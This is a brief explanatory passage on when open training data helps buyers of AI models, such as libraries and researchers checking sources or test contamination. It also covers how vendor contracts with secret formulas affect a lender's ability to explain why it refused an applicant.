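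A model with open training data is the better choice when the buyer needs to know where an answer could have come from. A library might want to check whether a quotation appeared in the training text, and researchers might want to make sure that their test questions did not. Open data would do little for the refused applicant, who is asking about the missed payment rather than the training text.

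Whichever model a lender buys, its contract with the vendor also affects whether it can explain its decisions. If the vendor keeps the formula secret, the lender can't see how even a four-line scorecard works, but it still has to tell applicants why it refused them.
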